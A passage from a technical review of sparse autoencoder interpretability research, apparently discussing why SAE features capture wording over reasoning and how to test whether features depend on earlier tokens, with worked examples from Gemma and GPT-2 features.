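The penalty reduces the cue's activation by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than $\lambda/2$. This is called soft thresholding. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the activation falls from 1 to 0.9.

The same reduction applies in every other direction, but there the values are much smaller. With $b = 1$ and 100 further dimensions, the typical value in each is 0.1, which is the same as the threshold. With 900 dimensions it is about 0.03, so nearly all the values become zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy that remains in these directions is at most

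$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The quantity $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical value in one direction. The table uses $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Its last column gives the expected energy, calculated directly instead of from the bound.

| Further dimensions ($k-1$) | Typical value in each | $u$ | Average number active | Bound on energy kept | Expected energy kept |
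|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | above 1, so uninformative | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 32 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The cue keeps 0.81 of its energy in every row (0.9 squared). The varying part always starts with the same total energy but loses almost all of it when spread over 900 dimensions. A feature for "wait" would then be easy to find, but the SAE's output would be missing most of what else distinguishes reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues use this result to motivate experiments, covered in a later section, on whether supposed reasoning features respond to wording.

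The paper proves a similar result for the Top-K rule. The SAE keeps the whole cue as long as it is among the largest activations. If the varying part is spread over more dimensions while the number of active features stays the same, the share of its energy that the SAE can keep falls towards zero. Keeping a constant share would require the number of active features to grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions.

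Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but their count of single-token features provides little evidence about whether the designs differ, or how much the form of sparsity matters. In six of the designs, 0.92–0.99% of features counted as single-token features. The method they used here considers only the 1% of features in each SAE whose direction matches one token most distinctly, so the result could hardly have exceeded 1%.

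### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on the variation being equal in all directions. No combination of directions then occurs more often than any other, so a single feature can't capture much of the variation. Language probably has more structure. For example, writers use some ways of introducing a step, such as "let us consider", far more often than others.

Suppose instead that each reasoning text contains the cue and exactly one of 900 other patterns, each with its own direction and a strength of 1. The variation still covers 900 dimensions, but only one of them is active at a time. Soft thresholding reduces that pattern from 1 to 0.9, as it does the cue, and the SAE keeps 81% of its energy. The loss depends on how many features a vector needs at once, so the total number of dimensions matters only when the variation is spread over all of them together.

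In this structured case, each of the 900 patterns occurs on average 900 times less often than the cue, so a small dictionary would probably have an entry for the cue but not for most of the patterns. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a fixed dictionary that contains every direction. A trained SAE has to learn its dictionary, so it can miss rare directions, but it can also learn a single entry for a combination that occurs often. The theorem also allows negative activations, which a ReLU encoder can't produce. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of how SAEs train.

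The cue in the theorem could also be any property that the model represents in one stable direction, not just a word. If a model had such a direction for "an infinitive comes next", the sparsity penalty would preserve it just as well as a direction for "wait". The result favours wording over grammar or reasoning only if the model represents wording in a stable direction and spreads the other two across many directions. Reasoning is plausibly spread out in this way because it can take many forms, but this is less obviously true of a grammatical category with few values.

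### Feature absorption

Sparse training can also favour one feature for a phrase over separate features for its parts. Suppose the direction for "this token is 'to'" and the direction for "the previous token was 'need'" are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. One feature pointing in the combined direction would need an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the L1 penalty would be about 29% lower. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this feature composition. The composed feature still takes up a dictionary entry, so it is most useful for common combinations.

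A related effect can leave gaps in the more general feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied pairs of properties where one implies the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could have one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short", and activate both on "short". But it can use one fewer activation if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the general feature stays inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption".

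The same effect also appeared in an experiment with four artificial properties in a 50-dimensional space. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one property could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the general property stopped firing whenever the specific property was present. The direction of the specific property's feature became the sum of the two properties' directions.

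In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, researchers found a feature that appeared to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction matched "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the general feature's direction did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature from the model sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the feature unrelated to "starts with S" had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" feature carried the first-letter information in place of the general feature.

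Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In SAEs with few active features, the general first-letter features were usually right when they fired but tended to miss many words. In SAEs with more active features, these features tended to miss fewer words but fire more often on the wrong ones.

General features can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for cases where features for "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction for fruit. If $k$ specific properties are active together and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, the shared direction alone is cheaper once the penalty on the number of active features exceeds

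$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of specific properties, not the number of dimensions. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested. It has no finite value when $k = 1$, because replacing one active feature with another leaves the same number active. Only one bigram can end at any position, so this effect shouldn't merge "need to" with "hopes to", although a dictionary with too few entries might merge them.

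Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, differs from the effect that Ma and colleagues describe. Absorption requires one property to imply another, and the more specific feature retains the information about the implied property. In Ma and colleagues' theorem, no property implies another, and the SAE loses most of the varying part. Chanin and colleagues tested spelling rather than phrases, but "need to" implies "to" in the same way that "short" implies "starts with S". If absorption also occurs with phrases, a feature that seems to fire on every "to" could be inactive after "need". It would then depend on the previous word even though all its strongest examples fit the label "to".

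## How to measure which earlier words a feature needs

Researchers can test whether a feature that fires on "to" needs an earlier word by changing the text before "to" and recording the activation again. They can also calculate how much of the feature's total activation falls on each token without changing the text. This takes less work but gives much weaker evidence about whether the feature needs earlier words.

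The measures are easier to compare using two invented features that both have an activation of 10 on the final "to" in "By Friday the tenants need to". The plain "to" feature is about as active on every other "to". The "need to" feature is strongly active only when "need" comes directly before "to".

### Running every token alone

A unigram scan, which runs each token in the vocabulary directly after the start-of-text marker, tests whether one token is enough to activate a feature. The result for feature $i$ is its highest activation on any token $v$:

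$$u_i = \max_v f_i(\text{start}, v)$$

*Tokenized SAEs* used this test to find that 76% of layer-8 features in GPT-2 small were active on at least one token. The percentage depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a feature's activation rises with the similarity between the model's vector and the feature's encoder row, so a very weak activation probably means the feature has detected nothing. They recommend a minimum threshold, and counted only activations above 5 when they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

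Suppose that "to" alone activates the plain "to" feature at 9.6 and the "need to" feature at 0.6. If any positive activation counts, the scan puts both features in the same group. With a threshold of 5, only the plain "to" feature passes. It helps to divide each result by the feature's activation in the full sentence, which gives 96% and 6%.

A high result is good evidence that the feature doesn't need an earlier word. A low result is harder to interpret, because the feature might depend on the word "need", a legal topic, or a position further from the start of the text. One way to check the last possibility is to put "to" at the end of an unrelated text as long as the original. With a Top-K SAE, it is safer to record the feature's value before the SAE discards the smaller activations.

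### Lengthening the text backwards

The minimum suffix measures how much of the preceding text a feature needs. Dooms and Wilhelm took the prompt that activated a feature most and ran the model on only its last token, then its last two, and so on. They recorded the shortest suffix that made the activation positive and the shortest that brought it to within 90% of the maximum. They included only features whose highest activation was above 10, to exclude those that never clearly respond to anything.

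In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, short suffixes were enough to activate all of these features, but in layer 10 some features needed longer ones. We would expect this if later layers combine information from more words. This test gives more direct evidence than a count of highlighted tokens, because the researchers removed the earlier words and measured the effect.

The invented features show why the two thresholds can give different answers:

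| Text given to the model | Plain "to" feature | "Need to" feature |
|---|---|---|
| to | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| need to | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| tenants need to | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| the tenants need to | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| By Friday the tenants need to | 10 | 10 |

For the plain "to" feature, both thresholds give a length of one. For the "need to" feature, whose trigger has two words, the first threshold gives one and the second gives three. The first is too short because it counts an activation of 0.6, which is too weak to mean much. The second is too long because it includes "tenants", which adds a little activation but isn't necessary. The jump from 0.6 to 7.5 is more informative than either length, so the activation at every length is worth reporting.

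The measure gives a length, but it doesn't identify which words inside the suffix matter. If a feature fires on "or" after "either" and ten tokens come between them, the minimum suffix is twelve tokens long even though only two are necessary. Repetition causes a similar problem. Dooms and Wilhelm describe a feature that is active only when the final token has appeared earlier in the prompt. Its minimum suffix would reach back to the earlier occurrence, so the length would differ from text to text.

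Replacing the words in the suffix one at a time would largely show which ones the feature needs. If changing "tenants" to "doctors" lowers the activation from 9.2 to 9.1, while changing "need" to "went" lowers it to 0, then the feature depends on "need" and barely on "tenants". The test should cover more than one prompt, since the strongest example might contain something that most of the feature's other examples lack.

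### Counting the tokens on which a feature fires

Ma and colleagues use a measure that requires no changes to the text. Let $M_i(v)$ be the sum of feature $i$'s activations at every occurrence of token $v$ in a body of text. The token concentration is the share of the total that falls on the feature's top 30 tokens, $T_i$:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{v \in T_i} M_i(v)}{\sum_v M_i(v)}$$

They also calculate the normalised entropy, which uses the whole distribution. If $q_i(v)$ is the share of the total that falls on token $v$, and there are $V$ different tokens, this is

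$$-\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_v q_i(v)\log q_i(v)$$

It is 0 when all the activation falls on one token and 1 when every token has an equal share.

The researchers applied the first measure to features that were more active on texts containing step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They selected 100 such features in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, covering three models. Between 30% and 78% of the features had a concentration above 0.5. These percentages don't describe SAE features in general, because the researchers chose features associated with reasoning texts.

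The share of features above 0.5 depended heavily on the text. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, it was 32% on a set of difficult maths problems and 63% on a set of general questions and answers. The share was higher on the general questions for all seven combinations of model and layer. Each dataset had its own 100 features, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the features and how much from the vocabulary of the texts.

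Ma and colleagues also compared all the layers of Gemma-3-4B on the maths problems. Concentration was lower and entropy was higher in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. They found similar trends in other models and concluded that the middle layers were the most plausible place to look for features that represent reasoning.

Neither measure can distinguish the two invented features. Suppose a body of text contains 2,000 occurrences of "to", 50 of them directly after "need". The "need to" feature has an average activation of 8 on those 50, for a total of 400, and is inactive on the rest. It also has a total activation of 25 spread evenly over 100 other common tokens. Its top 30 tokens account for 407.25 of the 425, so its concentration is 96%, and its normalised entropy is only 0.11. The feature is inactive on 97.5% of the occurrences of "to", but someone using only these two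 measures would conclude that it responds to that single word.

The plain "to" feature could have exactly the same concentration and entropy, but it is active nearly every time "to" appears, while this feature is active only 2.5% of the time. Concentration misses this difference because it measures only where the activation falls and ignores occurrences of "to" where the feature is inactive. The earlier single-token rules based on a feature's top twenty examples have the same weakness.

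There is some evidence of this disagreement in real features. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 73 of the 100 features chosen with the general questions had a concentration above 0.5. For 44 of the 100, inserting the words they fire on most into unrelated text did not measurably raise their activation. At least 17 features must therefore be in both groups. Some of these may fire on a word only when particular words come before it, but insertion could also have had little effect because the unrelated text already contained the same words.

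It would also be a mistake to assume that a feature with low concentration needs earlier words. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled one layer-8 feature "numbers". If a feature like this responds equally to hundreds of different number tokens, its concentration will be low even if it ignores everything before them.

Concentration can also be low for a feature that fires almost entirely on one word. Ma and colleagues choose the top 30 tokens by mean activation, and the mean for "to" in the example is only 0.2 because it includes the 1,950 occurrences where the feature is inactive. If the remaining 25 units of activation came from 50 rare tokens, each appearing once with an activation of 0.5, the top 30 would all be rare tokens. Concentration would fall from 96% to 4%, even though the feature would depend on "need" just as before. Excluding tokens that appear only a few times would reduce this problem.

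### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues calculate a similar entropy, but only from the passages where a feature is most active. They add up its activation on each token in those passages, convert the totals into shares $q_i(v)$, and calculate

$$H_i = -\sum_v q_i(v)\log q_i(v)$$

A feature's entropy is 0 bits if it fires on only one token and 1 bit if it divides its activation equally between two tokens.

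One experiment compared the trained Pythia models with three random versions and a control. The first version replaced every weight with a random one, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. The second did the same but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. The third used the weights the model had before training. The control was the trained model, given a new random vector in place of each occurrence of a token.

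A measure like entropy was needed because a more common one had failed to separate the trained and random models. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to distinguish correctly highlighted examples from wrongly highlighted ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Training gave a clearer advantage at the smallest model sizes. An explanation such as "the word 'to'" can be accurate whether or not the model has learned anything, so both trained and random models can score high.

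Entropy did differ, rising with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and say that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a feature is.

Entropy is an even less direct measure of dependence on earlier words. A feature that fires equally on "must", "should" and "ought" in any context has an entropy of about 1.6 bits, compared with 0 for the "need to" feature. Ranking the two by entropy would put the feature that needs no earlier word above the one that does.

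The results for Pythia and Gemma also differ in the late layers, where entropy kept rising in Pythia but fell in Gemma-3-4B after peaking in the middle layers. The two studies used different texts, and Heap and colleagues considered only the strongest examples, so the models themselves may not differ in this way. A feature can fire on very few tokens and still depend on a long stretch of text before them, so the fall in Gemma doesn't mean that its late-layer features need less context. In the minimum-suffix test, features in layer 10 of GPT-2 small needed more preceding text than those in layer 5.

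A model with random weights would also be a useful baseline for the minimum-suffix test. Its attention layers would still move some information between positions, so a few of its features might need two or three tokens even though the model hasn't learned any phrases.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling tests whether the order of the earlier words matters. For a single feature, the clearest version keeps the final token in place and rearranges only the words before it. In "By Friday the tenants need to", the five words before "to" can appear in 120 orders, and 24 of these put "need" next to "to". If the "need to" feature has an activation of 10 in the original order, averages 9 across those 24 orders and is 0 in the rest, its average over all the orders is 1.8. The plain "to" feature stays near 10, as would a feature that fires on "to" whenever "need" appears earlier.

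Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used shuffling to study features associated with particular languages. They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each language and selected those whose activity was concentrated in one or a few languages. They then shuffled the words within each text, repeated the selection, and compared the original set $A$ with the new set $B$ using their Jaccard similarity:

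$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.7 means that they share about 82% of their features.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and languages written in Cyrillic changed little, with similarity often above 0.7. Similarity was lower for several languages in Latin script. The Latin-script test texts included English, German, French, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The sets for individual neurons were fairly stable in every language.

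A plausible explanation is that a Thai character is enough to identify Thai, while many short tokens appear in several Latin-script languages. "De" is a common word in both French and Spanish, so a feature for one of them may need neighbouring words. Verma and colleagues similarly suggest that some SAE features depend on local patterns that shuffling disrupts. If the shuffle divided text only at spaces, it would leave Chinese, Japanese and Thai almost unchanged, because they don't normally put spaces between words. Splitting at spaces couldn't explain the stability of Korean or the Cyrillic languages, which do use them.

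The study doesn't settle whether phrase features depend on word order, because its selection rules exclude nearly all phrase features. To be selected, a feature had to be active on at least 10% of the tokens in some language and in at least 98% of the examples. A "need to" feature would be active far less often. The study also compares only which features are selected before and after shuffling, so a feature could be active on different words after shuffling and still be selected, as long as it was active about as often in the same languages.

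Verma and colleagues also tested how much the model relied on the neurons that shuffling affected. They disabled groups of neurons and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Disabling neurons selected both before and after shuffling multiplied the perplexity of Hindi text by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for neurons selected only in the original order. For English, the figures were 1.12 and 0.96. The language-associated neurons that depended on word order therefore seem to have mattered less for prediction, but the result may not hold for SAE features.

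### Rating features by hand

People can also judge complexity by reading a feature's examples. In June 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a five-point scale:

| Rating | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single token | The token "(" |
| 2 | A single word or token, including other spellings or languages | Mentions of "dog" |
| 3 | Moderate complexity, such as a phrase, a category or sentence structure | Website URLs |
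| 4 | High-level semantic structure | Return statements in code |
| 5 | Diverse contexts with an interesting common theme | Feelings of togetherness |

A separate scale measured how consistently the examples fitted the pattern. Anthropic's researchers used both scales to compare SAE designs. They rated 100 features without knowing which SAE each came from and found no discernible difference between the designs.

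Dooms and Wilhelm applied the scales to 20 features from each of several SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, also without knowing which SAE they were rating. The public RES-JB dictionary had an average complexity of 2.5. A standard SAE they trained themselves, with half as many features, averaged 1.1, and a Top-K SAE averaged 1.7. They warn that the samples are too small for firm conclusions.

The main advantage of rating by hand is that a reader can notice a pattern nobody thought to test. The scale is less useful for deciding whether a feature needs earlier words. The "need to" feature should get a 3, but a reader who looks only at the highlighted word would give it a 1. The scale also combines dependence on context with abstraction. A feature for "dog" in several languages ranks above a feature for "(", although neither needs any particular word before it. A 3 can mean a fixed phrase or a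 whole category, and these can differ greatly in how much they depend on word order.

### Which measures establish sequence sensitivity

To establish sequence sensitivity, a researcher has to show that both the choice and the order of earlier tokens matter. The unigram scan and the minimum suffix can show whether the final token is enough on its own and, if not, how far back the necessary words might be. Replacing those words one at a time, without changing the length, shows which ones matter. Shuffling the earlier words with the final token fixed then tests whether their order matters. Concentration, entropy and hand ratings can help a researcher choose which features to test, but they can't replace the tests.

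A feature might become inactive on shuffled text simply because the text no longer resembles normal language. Pairs of grammatical sentences that use the same words avoid this problem. For example, "I have what you need to" could continue with "finish the job", and "I need what you have to" could continue with "offer". Both contain the same six words and end in "to", so a large difference in activation at "to" must come from the order of the words before it. The "need to" feature should be active only in the first. If a feature is active only in the sentence with its phrase across many such pairs, that is strong evidence of sequence sensitivity.

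Finding no difference would be weaker evidence. A feature that responds to both "need to" and "have to" would be active in both sentences, even if it depended entirely on the word before "to". Detecting that dependence would require another pair, such as "I need what he went to" and "I went to what he need to", but the second sentence is ungrammatical. For a feature with many triggers, it is easier to vary the preceding word first to find which words activate the feature, then build pairs in which only one order contains a phrase that activates it.

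## Documented features for infinitives, modal phrases, lists and fixed expressions

Ma and colleagues documented 20 features from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a Google language model, in enough detail to check what each one responds to. For each feature, they printed three passages that strongly activate it and a description by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. They also printed two kinds of counterexample to the idea that the feature detects reasoning: texts without reasoning that reached at least half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that stayed below 5% of that maximum. The researchers recorded only the highest activation in each counterexample, so the results don't show which word produced it.

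Going by Gemini's descriptions, 13 of the 20 features respond to a grammatical construction or a phrase template, and four respond to vocabulary (444, 1148, 1430 and 14138). The other three combine the two. For example, Gemini described feature 13118 as detecting words such as "separately" within step-by-step instructions.

These proportions can't be extended to the rest of the 16,384 features in the dictionary. Ma and colleagues started with the 100 features that most clearly favoured reasoning texts over web text, kept the 22 whose activation did not measurably increase under token injection, and sampled 20 of those. The first step favours planning phrases, and the second removes many features that a few words can activate. The choice of reasoning texts also matters, since only 16 of the 100 features were in the top 100 for maths problems too. The texts behind these 20 features repeat a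 few stock phrases. "Initially, I need" appears in the printed examples for seven of the features, including one that Gemini described as vocabulary.

Several of the features may also respond to different words in the same template. If Gemini's descriptions of where they fire are correct, "First, I need to identify the" could activate feature 791 at the comma, features 13167, 4010 and 6048 at "I", feature 4510 at "to" and feature 34 at "the". This would resemble the chain of features that Bricken and colleagues found for a stock phrase in software licences. However, Ma and colleagues don't show these features firing together on one text.

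### Features on "I" and on the comma before it

Some of the descriptions include words that come after the position where the feature fires. Those words can't affect the activation, because attention only covers the current and earlier tokens. The table therefore shortens five of Gemini's descriptions to the part that could affect the activation.

| Feature | Description | Firing position | The most it can respond to |
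|---|---|---|---|
| 13167, 4010 | The phrase "First, I need to" | "I" | "First, I" |
| 6048 | "I" in statements such as "I need to" and "I should" | "I" | "I" after text that makes such a statement likely |
| 791 | A comma between an opener and "I need to" or "I must" | The comma | A comma after an opener |
| 4510 | "To" in infinitives of purpose or necessity | "To" | "To" after words that make such an infinitive likely |
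| 34 | "The", "its" or "their" in a procedural sentence | "The", "its" or "their" | The same, if the procedural words come first |

Gemini labeled features 13167 and 4010 as precise detectors of "First, I need to" that fire on "I". But "need to" has not appeared yet at that point, so the features can respond to at most "First, I" from that phrase. An earlier "need to" could still affect the activation, as in "I need to find my keys. First, I".

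The description probably combines what activates the feature with what usually follows. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a simpler feature, from a one-layer model, that fires on text such as "and I" and raises the model's score for "'ll" as the next token. The "'ll" is therefore part of the feature's effect, not its trigger. Features 13167 and 4010 might raise the probability of "need" in the same way, but Ma and colleagues don't report which next words these features make more likely.

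The counterexamples for these two features are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemini noted that feature 4010 had the same activation, about 677, on planning and on physical chores such as wiping a table, and concluded that the feature ignores meaning. But all three chore texts begin with "First, I need to", so the activation on "I" must be the same in all three. They amount to one test, and so do the three texts for feature 13167, which begin with the same words.

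All six texts also begin with the phrase. A feature that fires on "I" as the third token of a text would pass these tests even if "First" didn't matter. The printed reasoning passages don't rule this out, because all six begin at the comma and omit what came before it, which could have been "Next" or "Initially". Gao and colleagues used an automated method that checks for dependence on position by inserting a padding token at the start of the text.

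Four short texts would give a better test of these features:

- "First, I"
- "Today, I"
- "First, we"
- "We lit the stove. First, I"

A feature for "First, I" should be active at the end of the first and last texts but not the other two. If it is active only in the first two, it more likely depends on position.

Feature 6048 has a broader description, which covers "I" wherever the writer is stating a plan. One of its printed passages contains "I need to outline several key strategies" and then "First, I should consider indexing". The second "I" comes after a plan has started, so the feature could respond to the planning style of the earlier text, but not to the "should" that comes next.

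For feature 791, the printed passages include "To find the total number of seashells, I should add". At the comma, the model has processed an infinitive of purpose but not yet "I", so the feature could be responding to any comma after an introductory phrase. It is less likely to respond to every comma, because commas are common in ordinary web text and Ma and colleagues chose features that were more active on reasoning texts.

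### The infinitive "to"

Gemini described feature 4510 as a grammatical feature that detects "to" in expressions of purpose, such as "To open the grate", and necessity, such as "need to". All three printed reasoning passages contain "I need to" or "I needed to". The non-reasoning texts describe baking a cake, hiding from guards and assembling a bookshelf, and each contains "I need to" more than once. These texts show that the feature doesn't require abstract reasoning, but not that it detects infinitives.

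The paraphrases don't help much either, because the printed parts contain no "to" as a separate word. A feature for every "to", or one for "need to", would be active on all the non-reasoning texts and inactive on these paraphrases. For other features too, removing the construction also removed the token at the firing position. The printed paraphrases for 13167 and 4010 have no "I", those for 791 have no commas, and those for 34 have no "the", "its" or "their".

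One of the non-reasoning texts for feature 4510 includes both kinds of "to". In "I need to preheat the oven to 350 degrees", the first "to" introduces an infinitive and the second is a preposition. Recording the activation at each "to" would have allowed a direct comparison, but only the highest activation in the whole text was recorded, which doesn't show which "to" produced it.

A better test would use texts that end at "to" and differ in the words before it. The texts below are invented, and the last three columns show where the feature should be active under each explanation.

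| Text | Likely continuation | "Need to" | Any infinitive | Infinitive of purpose or necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenants need to | leave | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tenants hope to | stay | No | Yes | No |
| She borrowed a ladder to | reach the roof | No | Yes | Yes |
| She carried a ladder to | the shed | No | No | No |
| The tenants used to | complain | No | Yes | No |
| The tenants are used to | noise | No | No | No |
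| The train is due to | arrive | No | Yes | No |
| The delay is due to | snow | No | No | No |

A feature for every "to" would be active in all eight texts. The "used to" and "due to" pairs are especially useful because the word just before "to" is the same in both texts. If the feature is active after "The train is due to" but not after "The delay is due to", it can't be responding only to "due to". The ladder pair contrasts purpose with destination, though "She carried a ladder to" could also continue with "reach the roof".

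A feature for infinitives that activates on "to" does so before the verb appears, so it can reflect only how likely an infinitive is. Researchers could compare its activation with the total probability that the language model gives to verbs as the next word. If the two rise and fall together across many wordings, including rare ones, that would be good evidence for describing the feature as one for infinitives.

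The description is harder to accept for "To" at the start of a text. "To bake the perfect chocolate cake" and "To my surprise" start with the same word, so feature 4510 must have the same activation on "To" in both. An earlier sentence could make an infinitive more or less likely. For example, "To" probably introduces a step after a line of a recipe and a dedication after the title page of a novel.

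Gemini described feature 163 as detecting a larger construction, in which an opening infinitive of purpose is followed by a word such as "first" or "then" and a modal such as "must" or "should". Its non-reasoning texts don't use the first person. One begins "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to traverse", and another has "the corporation first must identify". This is decent evidence that the feature doesn't require "I", although the printed texts are cut off.

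It is less clear that the feature requires the opening infinitive. The parts of the three reasoning passages that Ma and colleagues printed don't contain one. One begins "Then, I needed to describe", another has only "Next, I thought" near the end, and the third has "I should provide". The non-reasoning texts combine all the elements in Gemini's description, so any one of them might have been enough to activate the feature. Removing "first", the modal and the infinitive one at a time would show which of them the feature depends on.

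### First person with modal verbs

The descriptions of features 928 and 14872 both involve a first-person pronoun and a modal such as "should" or "will", and 928's also involves infinitives. A feature can detect a combination like this if it fires on the later word. At "should" in "I should", the model has already processed "I", so the activation could depend on both words, whereas an activation on "I" can't depend on the modal that follows.

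The non-reasoning texts for feature 928 include an apology and arrangements for a social visit, so the feature isn't limited to solving problems. These texts contain many pronouns, modals and infinitives, while the printed paraphrases have no first-person pronouns. Comparing activation on the last word of "I should", "she should", "I often" and "she often" would separate the effects of first-person pronouns and modals. The feature should be active only in "I should" if it needs both, and also in "she should" if it needs just a modal.

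Gemini described feature 3810 as detecting "First, I need to [verb]" or "To tackle this… effectively", with verbs such as "identify" and "define". One paraphrase begins "First, we have to retrieve" and later contains "To add depth, I should", but the feature stayed below 5% of its highest activation throughout. Strong activation therefore requires more than "First", an obligation, several uses of "to", or an infinitive of purpose followed by "I should". The phrase "I need to" and words such as "tackle" and "identify" remain possible triggers.

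### Features described as vocabulary

For some of the vocabulary features, the paraphrases kept the planning style but changed the words. A paraphrase for feature 444 includes "I need to borrow", and one for feature 14138 includes "I need to extract the key figures". Neither feature responded, which is good evidence that "I need to" alone doesn't activate them. Gemini had described 444 as detecting nouns for tasks and structures, such as "process" and "topic". Its description of 14138 was a list with no obvious theme, including "birds", "eggs", "interface" and "tax".

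The evidence that these features detect particular words is weaker. In the non-reasoning texts for features 444, 1430 and 14138, many target words appear in asterisks. If the model also received the asterisks, they could have changed how the words split into tokens, and the features might have responded partly to the emphasis. Running the same texts without asterisks would remove this problem.

Feature 1148 may belong with fixed expressions instead. Gemini described it as detecting formal vocabulary for organising things, including "break down", "categorize" and "thoroughly". All three of its reasoning passages and all three non-reasoning texts contain "break down", while two of the paraphrases replace it with "split the big task into smaller bits". A feature for the phrase "break down" would fit these results. However, inserting short word sequences into unrelated text did not measurably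 raise the feature's activation, though it is unclear whether "break down" was among them. Testing texts such as "the old car might break down" would show whether the phrase activates the feature when it has nothing to do with dividing a task.

### Skipgrams and other patterns in GPT-2

The appendix to *Tokenized SAEs* lists features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small that Dooms and Wilhelm labelled by hand. Their SAE was designed to handle single tokens separately, so multi-word patterns are probably more common among its features than among a standard SAE's. Most labels have no example texts or measurements, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the Gemma features.

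Features 1, 8 and 21 are in a list of the dictionary's first 25 features. Dooms and Wilhelm picked out features 40, 1662 and 6913 as interesting. The table gives pairs of invented texts that would test each label by comparing the feature's activations on the last token of each text.

| Feature | Label | Texts to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "in the [word]" | "in the garden" and "near the garden" |
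| 8 | "shown that", "found that" or "revealed that" | "they have shown that" and "they have hoped that" |
| 21 | "to [word] and" | "to wait and" and "to Leeds and" |
| 40 | The colon in a clock time | "arrives at 3:" and "in Genesis 3:" |
| 1662 | "out of [number]" and similar patterns | "nine out of 10" and "stepped out of 10" |
| 6913 | A comma inside parentheses | "the tenants (a nurse," and "the tenants (both nurses) left," |

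Dooms and Wilhelm call features 1 and 21 skipgrams. Feature 21 could be tested on "to wait and", where "to" marks an infinitive, and "to Leeds and", where "to" is a preposition. If the feature is equally active on both, it is responding to the wording. If it is active only on the first, the label is too broad, and "to [verb] and" would be more accurate.

Feature 1 has its open slot at the end, so it presumably fires on almost any word after "in the". In the standard RES-JB dictionary for the same layer, Dooms and Wilhelm similarly labeled feature 3 as the token after "sorry" or "apologize". The replication that described the "and I" feature also found one for the token after "de", "se" or "le". Researchers could test features like these by keeping the earlier words fixed and trying a wide range of words after them.

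The label for feature 40 is more specific than the text before the colon justifies. The minutes come after the colon, so "3:" could begin a time, a Bible reference or a ratio. Dooms and Wilhelm write the pattern as a number from 1 to 12 followed by a colon, which is a safer description than "clock time" unless the feature also depends on earlier words such as "arrives at".

Feature 1662 covers several patterns, including "[number] by [number]", "[number] in [number]" and "Rated [number]". These could all be examples of one idea, such as a rating or a proportion, or they could be separate sequences that happen to share a feature. The phrase "stepped out of 10 Downing Street" contains "out of 10", as "nine out of 10" does, but doesn't express a proportion. If the feature is active on both, the wording alone is probably enough to activate it.

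A list of n-grams can't fully describe feature 6913, because the opening bracket can be any number of words before the comma. For the label to be accurate, the vector at the comma must also encode whether the bracket is still open. In "the tenants (both nurses) left,", a feature that responds to any comma after an opening bracket should be active on the comma, but a feature for commas inside parentheses should not.

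Dooms and Wilhelm print 20 passages for an unnumbered feature that they call a "direct object feature". Every passage contains a form of "keep", as in "keep you warm", "keeping it alive" and "keep your lenses fresh". "Object of 'keep'" is a better label, because the passages don't show that the feature responds to objects in general. The feature might instead respond to whatever token comes after "keep", which would fit many of the same passages. In ten of the 20, the object is a single word such as "you" or "it", so the feature would fire in the same place under either explanation.

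Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by recording the activation at every token in the other ten passages. In "keep your lenses", a feature for the token after "keep" should fire on "your", while a feature for the object should probably fire on "lenses" too. "They keep walking" would be another test, since "walking" comes after "keep" but isn't its object. Passages such as "made you laugh" would show whether the feature extends to other verbs.

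They also describe an "end of sentence feature" that raises the probability of ".", "," and "and". If it fires before the punctuation, it can detect only that the sentence could end there. One of its passages contains "members of the control board from funds of the department", where the sentence continues after "board". The feature may respond to the end of a noun phrase, where a full stop, a comma or "and" can naturally follow.

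### Lists and repeated items

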